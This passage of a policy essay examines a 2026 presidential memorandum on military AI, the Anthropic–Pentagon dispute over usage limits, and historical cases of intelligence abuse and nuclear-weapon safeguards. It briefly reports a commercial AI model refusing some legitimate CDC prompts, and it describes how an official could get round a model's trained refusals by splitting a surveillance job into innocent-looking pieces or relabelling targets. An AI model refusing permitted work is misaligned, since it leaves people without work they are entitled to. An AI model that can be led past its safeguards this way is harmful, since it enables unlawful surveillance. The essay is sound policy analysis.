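Section 2(c) directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, or disable, degrade or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations connects this clause to the Anthropic dispute, according to a Fudan University summary of its analysis. The clause covers what a company is able to do, and a company that promises not to switch off a model could still do so. An agency that takes the clause literally will therefore want the model on machines the company cannot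 reach. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a fielded model would also need permission to fix it. It is less clear whether a refusal that the developer trained into the model before delivery counts as preventing its use, though on Katsas's reasoning it might.

Section 3(b) requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year for needs such as urgent operations or testing. They must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require them to tell Congress. A waiver could cover a case like Mythos, where an agency wants a model from a company that its own department has shut out.

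Section 4(a) orders faster purchasing from several vendors. This sensibly protects against the failure of one supplier, but it also weakens any single company that wants to refuse the government.

Section 2(d) sets the limits on the government itself. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance at every level of command. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, dismissed such assurances as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). That is a little harsh, because a written prohibition gives an employee something to cite when refusing an order and an inspector a standard to apply. But the memorandum does not define unlawful surveillance, and like most such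 documents it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. It also leaves enforcement to the chain of command, which cannot be relied on when the unlawful order comes from the top.

The memorandum also cancels President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI and the guidance attached to it. That guidance listed prohibited uses, such as taking humans out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Other laws and policies still apply, but it is easier to check compliance with a specific list than with a general duty to obey the law.

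### What has followed the memorandum

Hegseth had until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, but he does not appear to have published a new version. The existing directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves the department to decide what is appropriate. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them, and notes that there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons". This was also a problem for Anthropic's contract, because a ban on lethal autonomous warfare is unclear without an agreed definition.

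A policy on AI in national security systems was due at the same time as a classified annex. Outsiders will not see the annex, so they cannot tell whether it tightens the public rules or makes exceptions to them.

The Department of Homeland Security has meanwhile revised its own AI policy, although not necessarily because of the memorandum. Its chief AI officer may now waive any requirement, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS", if the exception is consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy and the officer documents the reasons, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The policy covers the department's intelligence staff and still forbids them to rely solely on AI for arrests and searches. Because one official can waive the department's own prohibitions, the law is the only fixed limit, much as it is in a contract that allows "all lawful uses".

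### The case against a company veto

Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but neither chooses Anthropic's chief executive. According to MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that control of military operations belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". This objection applies even if Anthropic's limits are wise, because if one company may withhold its model from a lawful operation on principle, another may do so to protect its sales in China.

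A veto can also endanger soldiers in combat. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, stresses the uncertainty created when a supplier of a vital system reserves control over lawful uses. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin noted that this was an offer to relax the limits, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. Even so, an officer defending a ship against a swarm of drones cannot wait for a company's permission. If the defensive system fires by itself and one of the incoming aircraft has a crew, the officer may not even know whether a call is necessary.

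At a hearing in July, government lawyers added that guardrails the military did not know about could endanger soldiers and civilians, according to Lawfare's live coverage. This is a good argument for making suppliers disclose every restriction, but a weaker one against restrictions that Anthropic had written into the contract and argued about for months.

Anthropic's reliability argument does not fully answer the democratic objection either. A manufacturer's warning about a product's limits is necessary information for the buyer, and the Pentagon would be foolish to ignore it. But officials who have heard the warning and run their own tests could still decide that the risk is worth taking. The argument will also stop applying once the models are reliable enough. Anthropic's case for the surveillance limit is stronger, because a model that works perfectly would make mass surveillance worse.

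### The case for letting a company refuse

If a contract allows all lawful uses, the government's own lawyers initially decide which uses are lawful, sometimes in secret. A court can overrule them only if someone with a right to sue knows about the programme and brings a case, and people under secret surveillance rarely know about it. Congress can change the law, but it usually acts after a practice becomes public.

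The Pentagon has said that it wants neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limits would have ruled out little that it wanted to do. Officials can reply that they objected to the principle, and that vague terms would have let the company decide what counted as "mass" surveillance. This reply has some merit, but it is a reason to negotiate better definitions, as Michael and Amodei were still doing on 4 March. A public assurance also doesn't bind later officials, whereas a contract would last until it expired or someone openly changed it.

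One company's refusal is a weak check when others will sell to the government. It can delay a programme or make it more expensive, but a determined department will find another model. Refusal may be more valuable as a way of alerting the public. Without Anthropic's refusal, the public would have heard much less about what the Pentagon wanted its AI contracts to permit. People with long experience of secret work also supported the company. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among those who urged the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.

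This kind of alarm works only if a company can refuse without risking ruin. Both sides accept that the Pentagon may buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Losing the contract is a normal consequence of refusing its terms. Hegseth's order of 27 February went much further by telling contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Lin called that a secondary boycott and found that the statute did not authorize it.

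Much of the conflict between these arguments disappears if a company can refuse before a sale but not during an operation. If it refuses before the sale, the Pentagon still has time to find another supplier. A remote shutdown in the field could get people killed, so section 2(c) rightly forbids it. These rules don't settle what the government may do with a model once it has one, and that should not be left to whichever company wins the contract. Congress could pass legal limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would apply whichever company supplied the model and would have the democratic authority that Anthropic's terms lack. Until it does, a company's right to decline is a modest safeguard worth keeping.

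### Who can refuse in practice

Suppose an official, relying on a legal opinion that allows it, asks a model to compile files on Americans who attended a protest. If the contract permits "all lawful uses", the company has little ground for complaint even if it finds out, unless it can persuade a court that the opinion is wrong. A contract that prohibits mass surveillance of Americans gives the company a better claim, but it still has to learn of the request. According to Judge Lin's order, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov. A monitor gave prompts risk scores, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Enforcement therefore depended on the government reporting its own breaches. The contract would have been enforceable only if it had given someone outside the agency access to the logs.

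Refusals trained into the model do not depend on the company seeing how it is used, and they are copied along with the weights. They are also easy to get wrong. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. The official in the example might avoid a refusal by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces or describing the protesters as foreign agents. An agency with its own copy of the weights could retrain the model. Since September, a ruling has also let the Pentagon exclude the supplier because of such training. Whether developers should train models to refuse illegal orders is a separate design question.

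The host, meaning the company that runs the servers, has the most direct power to refuse, because it can block the official's request and close the account. Claude Gov ran on partners' platforms, and Anthropic could not alter a model or shut it down after delivering it. The cloud provider or contractor hosting the model may still be able to stop the work, but it did not write the limits on use and may have large government contracts of its own to protect.

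OpenAI's cloud-only arrangement leaves it with more practical power than Anthropic had, even though its contract accepted the Pentagon's standard. Section 2(c) now puts that arrangement in doubt, because it directs agencies to remove a company's ability to block military requests, and OpenAI's filters can do that. The government has reason to worry about depending on an outside host. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June, although the cause was the administration's own export-control order and not a decision by Anthropic. If agencies respond by moving models onto their own machines, no one from the company will be in a position to block an official's request, and any refusal will have to come from the model, through its training, or from a colleague.

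## How security agencies have misused their powers, and how it came to light

An agency that runs a model on its own machines has to police its own staff, and the history of American surveillance gives some idea of how well agencies do that. Other countries' services may have behaved no better, but Congress, the courts and inspectors general have forced American agencies to disclose far more. The known abuses range from analysts who spied on their lovers to White House staff who bypassed an act of Congress.

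### Employees who spied on their partners

In August 2013, soon after the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked details of NSA spying, Senator Chuck Grassley asked how often the agency's staff had deliberately misused its surveillance. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) replied with a list of 12 proven cases since January 2003. At least eight involved a spouse, a lover or a former partner, and all 12 people had acted without authority.

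In the longest case, from roughly 1998 to 2003, an employee posted abroad used the system to collect and listen to calls from the phone numbers of nine foreign women. The case ended because one woman, who worked for the US government and was sleeping with him, told a colleague that she thought he was listening to her calls.

Five of the 12 cases came out through a lie-detector test or the employee's own admission. Audits of the agency's search logs found four, its compliance office found one, and the woman's colleague reported one. The inspector general did not explain how the remaining case came to light.

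Audits could detect misuse within days. One member of the military searched for six of a former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access, and an audit found the searches four days later. Confessions took much longer, and one employee who looked up his girlfriend's phone number in 2004 admitted it only in 2011, before a lie-detector test. The system had shown him the records of her calls because she was foreign, but it had blocked a search for his own home number because that number belonged to an American.

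All four cases the audits found involved searches of data the agency already had. The inspector general described four other employees who ordered new collection on someone's phone, and audits caught none of them. A log is useful only for the kinds of activity that someone reviews.

Seven of the 12 resigned or retired before the agency could discipline them. The others received punishments such as a reprimand, a loss of rank or a loss of access. At least six cases went to the Justice Department, but the letter mentions no prosecution. For two more, the NSA's records were too poor to show whether anyone had referred them.

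### Improper FBI searches

In 2008, Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, letting agencies collect foreigners' communications without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI can search the collection for a particular American. According to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, each search must aim to find foreign intelligence, be reasonably tailored to finding it, and rest on specific facts that make success likely. For several years, until about 2016, overseers found no significant problems with these searches.

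In April 2022 the secret court that supervises the programme reported in a ruling that the FBI had run more than 278,000 improper searches. The ruling became public in May 2023. According to McBrien (2023), in *Unsealed Surveillance Court Document Reveals 702 Misuse*, the FBI had searched for information about crime victims, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol and people arrested at protests over the police killing of George Floyd. One batch search covered 19,000 donors to a losing congressional candidate. Lawfare's *FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* notes that the court warned it could sharply limit how many FBI staff had access. The court still approved the bureau's revised procedures.

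EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Improperly Searched for U.S. Senator* (2023) reports that an April 2023 ruling disclosed searches for a US senator, a state senator and a state judge. The judge had complained to the FBI about a police chief. Nobody has shown that all these searches were part of a single plan. Many staff broke the rule during ordinary work, partly because the FBI's software used to include Section 702 data in a search unless the user opted out.

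The number of searches has since fallen steeply. The FBI ran nearly 3.4 million in the year to November 2021 and about 204,000 the year after, according to Fox News. AP's *Report finds big drop in FBI’s use of intelligence database* (2025) gives totals of 57,094 for 2023 and 5,518 for 2024. The number rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

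Compliance improved too. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a fact sheet from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, reports a compliance rate of 98.9% among the searches that the FBI identified and the Justice Department reviewed. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, inferred that new rules were deterring unnecessary searches but worried that agents had also become reluctant to run proper ones, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

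These figures leave out searches made with a filter that let FBI staff narrow a large set of results to one American's messages. Staff used it without the lawyer's approval and written reasons that the law requires for a search, and nobody tracked or audited its use. Goitein (2026) pointed out in testimony to Congress that the number of these searches and the share that broke the rules are therefore unknown. The Justice Department shut the tool down in 2024, but the FBI, the NSA and the CIA reportedly went on using similar ones, according to the Brennan Center, a civil liberties group.

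In March 2026 the court reportedly ruled that narrowing results to one American's messages counts as a search for that person, and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. The administration had not published the ruling by late October, six weeks after a legal deadline, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but the ruling allows collection to continue until March 2027.

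The filters are not described as AI, but the same question would arise with an AI model. If an analyst asked the model to summarise what one person wrote, officials could argue that nobody had searched for that person.

### COINTELPRO

Between 1956 and 1971, FBI headquarters approved 2,370 secret operations against domestic political groups under programmes it called COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program". The fullest account is the Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), from a Senate investigation led by Frank Church that followed press reports of domestic spying by the CIA.

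FBI agents wrote anonymous letters accusing activists of adultery to break up their marriages. They tried to get people fired, and had the tax authorities audit a professor to distract him from politics. They also falsely labelled members of violent groups as police informers, which could have got them killed. The bureau first targeted the Communist Party, and later added the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, black organisations (including Martin Luther King's nonviolent one) and the "New Left", a term nobody at the bureau could define.

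As part of its campaign against King, the bureau mailed him a recording from microphones hidden in his hotel rooms. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) reports that King and his advisers understood the enclosed note as a threat to release the tape unless he killed himself.

As part of COINTELPRO's approval process, FBI headquarters reviewed each risky proposal and weighed the likely damage to the target against the benefit to the bureau. A supervisor explained that before approving a letter to someone's spouse, he would want to know what a break-up would achieve. But the man who ran the FBI's intelligence division for ten years testified that he never once heard anyone ask whether a plan was legal.

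Few people outside the FBI knew much about the programmes. The FBI could show that some attorneys general, presidential advisers and members of Congress had at least some notice of two of the five, though not of the most harmful methods. There is no record that any of them asked for more information. One former attorney general told the committee he had been too busy to know what the FBI was doing, and another told it he could not have stopped the FBI anyway.

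In March 1971 a group of activists exposed the FBI's COINTELPRO programmes by burgling one of the bureau's offices in Media, Pennsylvania, and sending its files to newspapers. The FBI ended the programmes the next month "for security reasons". It later told the Church Committee that it had found no similar operations since then, but the bureau and the committee went on to find three.

The Church Committee exposed other agencies too. The CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters over 20 years, and the NSA had obtained millions of private telegrams from cable companies over 28 years. CIA officials knew that opening mail was illegal, but they worried instead about the "flap potential" if anyone found out. In 1970 the heads of the CIA and FBI signed a document in which they falsely told President Nixon that the mail opening had stopped and asked to resume it. Nixon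 agreed, then changed his mind five days later, but the CIA kept opening letters.

Few officials faced punishment. A jury convicted two former FBI leaders in 1980 over later break-ins, and President Reagan pardoned both. The more lasting result was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which created the court that later caught the FBI's improper searches.

### The CIA's search of Senate files

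In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee began a full investigation of the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. Its staff read the files at a CIA site, on a network that the agency built and ran. The committee had its own closed-off drive on that network, and within the CIA only technicians were supposed to have access to it.

By January 2014, CIA officials suspected that Senate Intelligence Committee staff had a set of internal CIA documents known as the Panetta Review. In *Feinstein Statement on Intel Committee's CIA Detention, Interrogation Report*, the committee's chair, Feinstein (2014), said the agency had admitted in the review to serious wrongdoing that it was now disputing. CIA lawyers directed technicians to search the committee's drive, then asked counterintelligence staff whether anyone had opened or printed the documents.

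Senior officials discussed this work on 14 January, and nobody objected. That evening the director, John Brennan, ordered it to stop. But the agency's security office continued and read five emails belonging to committee staff, according to the CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014).

Brennan himself told Feinstein about the search the next day, when he raised the issue of the staff's access to the documents. ABA Journal's *Feinstein* reported that when she made the dispute public in March, Brennan denied that the CIA had hacked the committee's computers, saying "Nothing could be further from the truth". That summer, the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014) contradicted him. It found that two lawyers and three technicians had improperly accessed the drive or caused others to, and that the technicians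 had not been candid with investigators. The CIA had also relied on inaccurate information when it reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes.

The Justice Department opened no criminal investigation of either side. Brennan appointed an accountability board, which disagreed with the inspector general and recommended no discipline. The board reasonably pointed out that the two sides had never signed an agreement on handling security breaches, and that CIA staff had often searched the drive for misplaced documents, sometimes at the committee's request. But the agency knew the committee objected to interference. In 2010 the CIA had removed more than 900 documents from the committee's side of the network, and the White House had agreed this should not happen again without notice.

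### Iran-Contra

In October 1984, Congress barred the CIA, the Pentagon and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities" from supporting the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Staff of the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy office, took over that support. Oliver North, a Marine officer there, ran a private supply network with money from foreign governments and donors. He also funded it with at least $3.8 million in profits from secret arms sales to Iran.

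A lawyer for a White House intelligence oversight board argued in a secret 1985 opinion that the ban did not cover the council. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, assured Congress that his staff were obeying the law. His successor, John Poindexter, approved the use of the Iranian money and testified that he had kept this decision from President Reagan so that Reagan could deny knowing about it.

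The operation lasted about two years. In October 1986 Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and captured an American crewman, and in November a Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales. Justice Department lawyers then found a memo in North's office that connected the two. North had been shredding documents, but copies of the staff's emails survived on backup tapes.

An independent counsel, Lawrence Walsh, charged 14 people and convicted 11. Appeals courts overturned the convictions of North and Poindexter because their testimony to Congress, given under immunity, might have influenced witnesses at their trials. President George H. W. Bush pardoned six people in 1992. A case against a CIA officer collapsed because the administration refused to release classified information needed for the trial.

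### Recent misuse of AI tools

Police forces provide some of the clearest recent cases. A New Orleans ordinance allowed facial recognition only in searches for specific suspects in violent crimes. But for about two years, the city's police received automatic alerts from a private camera network that scanned passers-by for wanted people. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests. The police superintendent suspended them in April 2025, and the Washington Post revealed the practice a month later.

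In November 2025 state investigators in Georgia arrested the police chief of Braselton, a small town, on charges of using automatic number-plate cameras to stalk people. If the charges are true, the case resembles those at the NSA, except that the person misusing the system ran the department.

In a third case, the Guardian and two partner outlets reported in August 2025 that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military that spring and found no breach of its terms. It looked again after the report, and in September it cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services. The unit had broken Microsoft's terms, though not necessarily Israeli law, and Microsoft learned of the breach through the journalists' reporting.

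### Who found the abuse

| Case | Who approved it | Time until someone who could object found out | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA employees | Nobody | Four days to seven years | Mostly confessions and log audits |
| FBI searches | No single person | Often unclear | Official reviews and court rulings |
| COINTELPRO | FBI headquarters | About 15 years for most of the public | A burglary |
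| CIA search | CIA lawyers, with senior officials' knowledge | About a week | The director's own disclosure |
| Iran-Contra | The national security adviser | About two years | A downed plane and a magazine |

Internal controls worked best against people who acted alone or broke rules in ways that left a record, and worked badly when leaders had approved the abuse. FBI headquarters used its controls to run COINTELPRO, and in the Iran-Contra case the White House's own oversight lawyer supplied the excuse. The Church Committee blamed senior officials most, because they were responsible for making the agencies obey the law.

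The CIA's inspector general is a partial exception. He worked inside the agency and still established what had happened, contradicting its director, but he could not make the director punish anyone.

These five cases were chosen to illustrate different kinds of abuse, so they can't show how often each method of discovery works. They also include only abuses that someone discovered. A programme may still be secret if its leader kept it small and wrote little down, and nobody stole its files.

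### Abuse that the rules allowed

Some of the worst conduct broke no clear rule. Until 1965, no regulations governed how the intelligence agencies used hidden microphones in certain kinds of cases. In 1954, weeks after the Supreme Court denounced police in California for bugging a defendant's bedroom, the attorney general told the FBI that he did not think the decision applied to national security. The FBI investigated the NAACP, the leading black civil rights organisation, for more than 25 years to see whether it had Communist connections, although a report in the first year found that it tended to avoid Communist activities.

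The Rockefeller Commission, which President Ford appointed to examine the CIA's domestic activities, found that some were plainly unlawful and others legally doubtful. Presidents had ordered some of these activities. The search filters and Iran-Contra were also legally doubtful at first, and officials relied on a convenient reading of the law that few outsiders could challenge.

An audit would have caught the analyst who looked up his girlfriend, but not the investigation of the NAACP.

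### What "one per year" leaves out

The agencies reply that violations are a tiny share of what they do. After the inspector general's letter, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, put deliberate abuse at "Essentially, one per year", according to the 2013 news report *NSA employee spied on nine women without detection, internal file shows*. That would be an excellent record for an agency with tens of thousands of staff.

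But the 12 cases are only those the NSA found. If it caught one offender in four, there were 48, and if it caught one in 20, there were 240. Even 240 would be a small share of the staff over a decade, so the agency could be right that deliberate abuse was rare. But the low count alone does not prove this, because weak detection would also produce a low count. Five of the 12 cases depended on someone admitting what they had done, which gives reason to think that others kept quiet.

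The FBI has acknowledged this problem in another part of its work, the inquiries called assessments, which agents can open without evidence of a crime. It relies on staff to report their own violations of the assessment rules. GAO (2026), Congress's audit office, found that the bureau knew self-reporting probably undercounts violations but had not examined whether other tools could find them.

The 98.9% compliance rate for Section 702 is better evidence, because reviewers checked the searches instead of relying on staff to report their own violations. At that rate, about 80 of the 7,413 searches in 2025 would have been improper. But if staff also ran another 7,413 searches through the filters, and one in ten of those was improper, overall compliance would fall to about 94% and about 820 searches would have been improper, ten times as many.

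A small share of an agency's actions can also do great harm. COINTELPRO's 2,370 operations averaged about three a week over 15 years, a tiny part of the FBI's work. If each had been counted as one violation among millions of routine acts, the FBI's compliance rate would have been close to 100 percent.

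## Nuclear weapons: guarding against one's own officials

American intelligence agencies often caught misuse of surveillance only after it had happened, sometimes years later. A single misused nuclear weapon could destroy a city, so nuclear states have tried to make unauthorised use difficult. The American measures are the best documented. They protect against a lone officer, a captured weapon or a mutinous unit, but none was designed to stop a president from using the weapons.

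### Civilian custody of American bombs

After the Second World War, Congress rejected a proposal to let serving officers help run the country's new atomic agency. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead gave the bombs to the Atomic Energy Commission, a body of five civilians, though the president could transfer the weapons to the military. The Army handed over its stockpile in the last weeks of that year, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978).

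Civilian custody protected mainly against a mutinous or overeager military unit, which would not have a working bomb to drop. This was practical because the nuclear core of the early bombs was a separate piece, which civilians could keep locked away while the Air Force trained with the rest.

The armed forces wanted the weapons under a single military command, ready for an emergency. They also argued that crews could not rely on a bomb they had never handled or repaired. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain. President Truman left the bombs with the commission in July 1948. He said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one, according to the diary of his defence secretary, James Forrestal.

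The military gained custody in stages. Truman transferred nine cores to the Air Force in 1951, during the Korean War. President Eisenhower split custody between the commission and the Pentagon in the mid-1950s, and by 1959 the military had full custody of the weapons at its own storage sites. It took custody of the rest in 1967. Commanders wanted the weapons close to the aircraft and missiles that would carry them, and newer designs sealed the core inside the weapon, so civilians could no longer hold it separately.

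The military kept some separation between the people who had custody of nuclear weapons and the people who would use them. In the late 1960s, state National Guard units ran more than half of the air defence sites in the continental United States, including sites with nuclear-armed Nike Hercules missiles. Guard members were not Pentagon employees and could not have custody of the warheads. A federal detachment at each site therefore controlled access to a plug that the crew needed to arm the warheads.

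### Coded locks

In 1960 a congressional committee visited American nuclear weapons in Europe and found that only one 18-year-old sentry with a carbine protected them against theft or unauthorised use (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013, *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*). The United States had assigned some of these weapons to allied forces, and President Kennedy wondered whether the arrangement "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive.

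On 6 June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks, later called permissive action links, for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands. His order, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (White House, 1962), came with a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Most of the larger weapons would get an electromechanical lock that had to receive a preset number before the weapon would work. Bombs that could not take one would get a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Wiesner expected the programme to cost about $23 million and finish by August 1964.

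Wiesner listed the threats that a lock might answer, from the easiest to the hardest:

- A lone "psychotic" with access to a weapon. Wiesner thought the locks would probably be decisive here.
- A failure to meet the legal and political requirement of American control. He left this question to others.
- American or allied troops who use a weapon without permission during a crisis or a battle. The locks would "certainly deter" them, provided that a higher headquarters held the code.
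- An organised group or foreign power that seizes a weapon by force. The locks could not fully stop captors who had time to work around them, so Wiesner wanted research into weapons that would destroy themselves if anyone tried.

The protection depends on who has the code. Wiesner pointed out that in an emergency, commanders could give it to the American custodian in the field, which would return both readiness and risk to their earlier levels.

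The political scientist Peter Feaver describes a conflict between "always" and "never". A weapon should always fire when the proper authority orders it and never fire otherwise, but measures that serve one aim often weaken the other. In the Sokolski and Tertrais collection, Tertrais agrees with Feaver that nuclear states tend to favour "always".

The history of the locks supports this. In March 1963 the locks for NATO weapons received the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). But in August the Pentagon put off a decision on locks for Minuteman, its main land-based missile, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later wrote that after the missiles got locks, the Air Force kept every code set to eight zeros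 until 1977. The Air Force has denied this. American and Soviet submarine crews could physically launch their missiles without any outside code until the early 1990s, and British crews still could in 2013.

### The two-person rule and personnel screening

In 1958, Fred Iklé and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, studied the risk of an unauthorised detonation. They recommended coded locks and a rule requiring at least two people to arm a weapon. The Air Force soon adopted a two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon and each person present must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman control centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

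The two-person rule protects against a lone officer. It does little against two people acting together and nothing against a whole unit in revolt. The Air Force reduced the risk of two people launching a Minuteman missile together by normally requiring a second crew, in another control centre, to confirm the launch.

Personnel screening also guards against individuals. Since the early 1960s, the Pentagon has checked the medical records, conduct and background of people who work with nuclear weapons, and their commanders and doctors continue to monitor them. In the mid-1970s it removed about 5,000 people a year, roughly 4% of those in the programme, often for drug use. All of them had passed the first check, which suggests that continued monitoring matters. Screening can also make a mutiny less likely by keeping out people with divided loyalties, but it cannot stop one that reliable officers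 come to support.

### Why the president is an exception

An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. Officers check that the order comes from the president, and the two-person rule and the coded locks help prevent anyone from using the weapons without such an order. These safeguards therefore strengthen the president's control over the military but do not limit the president.

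In 1973, Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. Officers have a duty to refuse a plainly illegal order, but a launch crew has only minutes to act and knows almost nothing about why the president ordered the launch.

In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's state of mind, reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. If he did, he was improvising a safeguard that the law did not provide, and a less scrupulous defence secretary could have used the same instruction to take control.

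### The French test during the Algiers putsch

On the night of 21 April 1961, four French generals began a coup in Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. At Reggan, about 1,000 miles to the south, French scientists were preparing to test a nuclear device. They had postponed the test to 1 May because the device needed more work, but after the coup began, Paris ordered them to go ahead on or after 24 April.

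Maurice Challe, the leader of the coup, telephoned Jean Thiry, the general in charge of the test, and asked him to save his "little bomb" for the rebels. The two men knew each other well, and Thiry hesitated for about a day. Some of the troops at the base openly sympathised with the coup. To move the device to the test tower, the staff sent an empty convoy under heavy guard, while an engineer drove the essential parts in his small Citroën.

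Thiry went ahead with the test at 6:05 a.m. on 25 April, despite sandstorms. The explosion was roughly one kiloton, far below the 6 to 18 kilotons the scientists had expected. The generals had given up about four hours earlier, but nobody at Reggan knew.

Historians disagree about how close the rebels came to getting the device. In 1968 Donald Brennan wrote that France had detonated it to keep the rebels from getting it. Brian Jenkins of RAND spoke to former French officials and dismissed the story in 2008, but RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) describes a later book in which he treats the danger as conceivable. Tertrais, who drew on witnesses' accounts and information from the French atomic energy commission, thinks de Gaulle brought the test forward mainly to show that he was still in charge. He thinks people at the base did fear a seizure, but concludes that the device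 was never really at risk.

Tertrais has good evidence that the rebels could not have used the device as a weapon, since assembling it required equipment built into the test tower, though they might still have used it for blackmail. Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan, commenting in the same collection, are less reassured because the outcome depended on Thiry, who actively considered Challe's request. Their view is more convincing, because nobody at the base had a clear way to stop Thiry if he had sided with Challe.

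### The Soviet briefcase in August 1991

The Soviet president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each had a briefcase, called a Cheget, that connected them to the nuclear command system. On 18 August 1991 a group that included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. At 4:32 p.m. the KGB cut his communications, including the link to his briefcase.

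The officers with the briefcase worked in a guesthouse about 100 metres from Gorbachev. They answered only to him, but the KGB controlled the telephones and the gates. When their commander in Moscow asked about the fault, his staff told him that a rock slide had damaged the cable. The next day the General Staff had the officers fly the briefcase to Moscow, with its memory erased. Gorbachev regained control only after the coup failed and he returned to Moscow early on 22 August, according to The Moscow Times.

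Nikolai Sokov, in the Sokolski and Tertrais collection, argues that once the president's briefcase went silent, the other two briefcases gained full powers. The plotters could then have raised the alert level and, if the warning system reported an attack, ordered a nuclear response. Sokov cites an airman near Khabarovsk who said that on 19 August, personnel loaded nuclear weapons onto his regiment's bombers for the first time he could remember.

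Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, nearly reaches the opposite conclusion. On his account, the commanders of the missile forces, navy and air force agreed to block the plotters' orders, and operators in Moscow switched off the two remaining briefcases. The colonel responsible for the system testified that it could not work without the president's terminal. But Tsypkin also cites a senior Soviet official who said the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president.

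Too much about the Soviet system remains secret for the dispute to be settled. Sources even disagree about which side one of the three briefcase holders took. Tsypkin counts Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, as a supporter of the coup, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) corrected an article that had said so, and Gorbachev denied it. Two weeks after the coup, Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev in Moscow about nuclear control and "was not reassured", according to the National Security Archive (2021).

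Both accounts agree that Gorbachev lost control without anyone having to break a code, because the KGB ran both his bodyguards and his telephones. Later that year, the authorities moved both jobs from the KGB to separate bodies. This made it harder for one disloyal agency to isolate the president, but it added no new way to restrain him.

### A. Q. Khan and the Pakistani state

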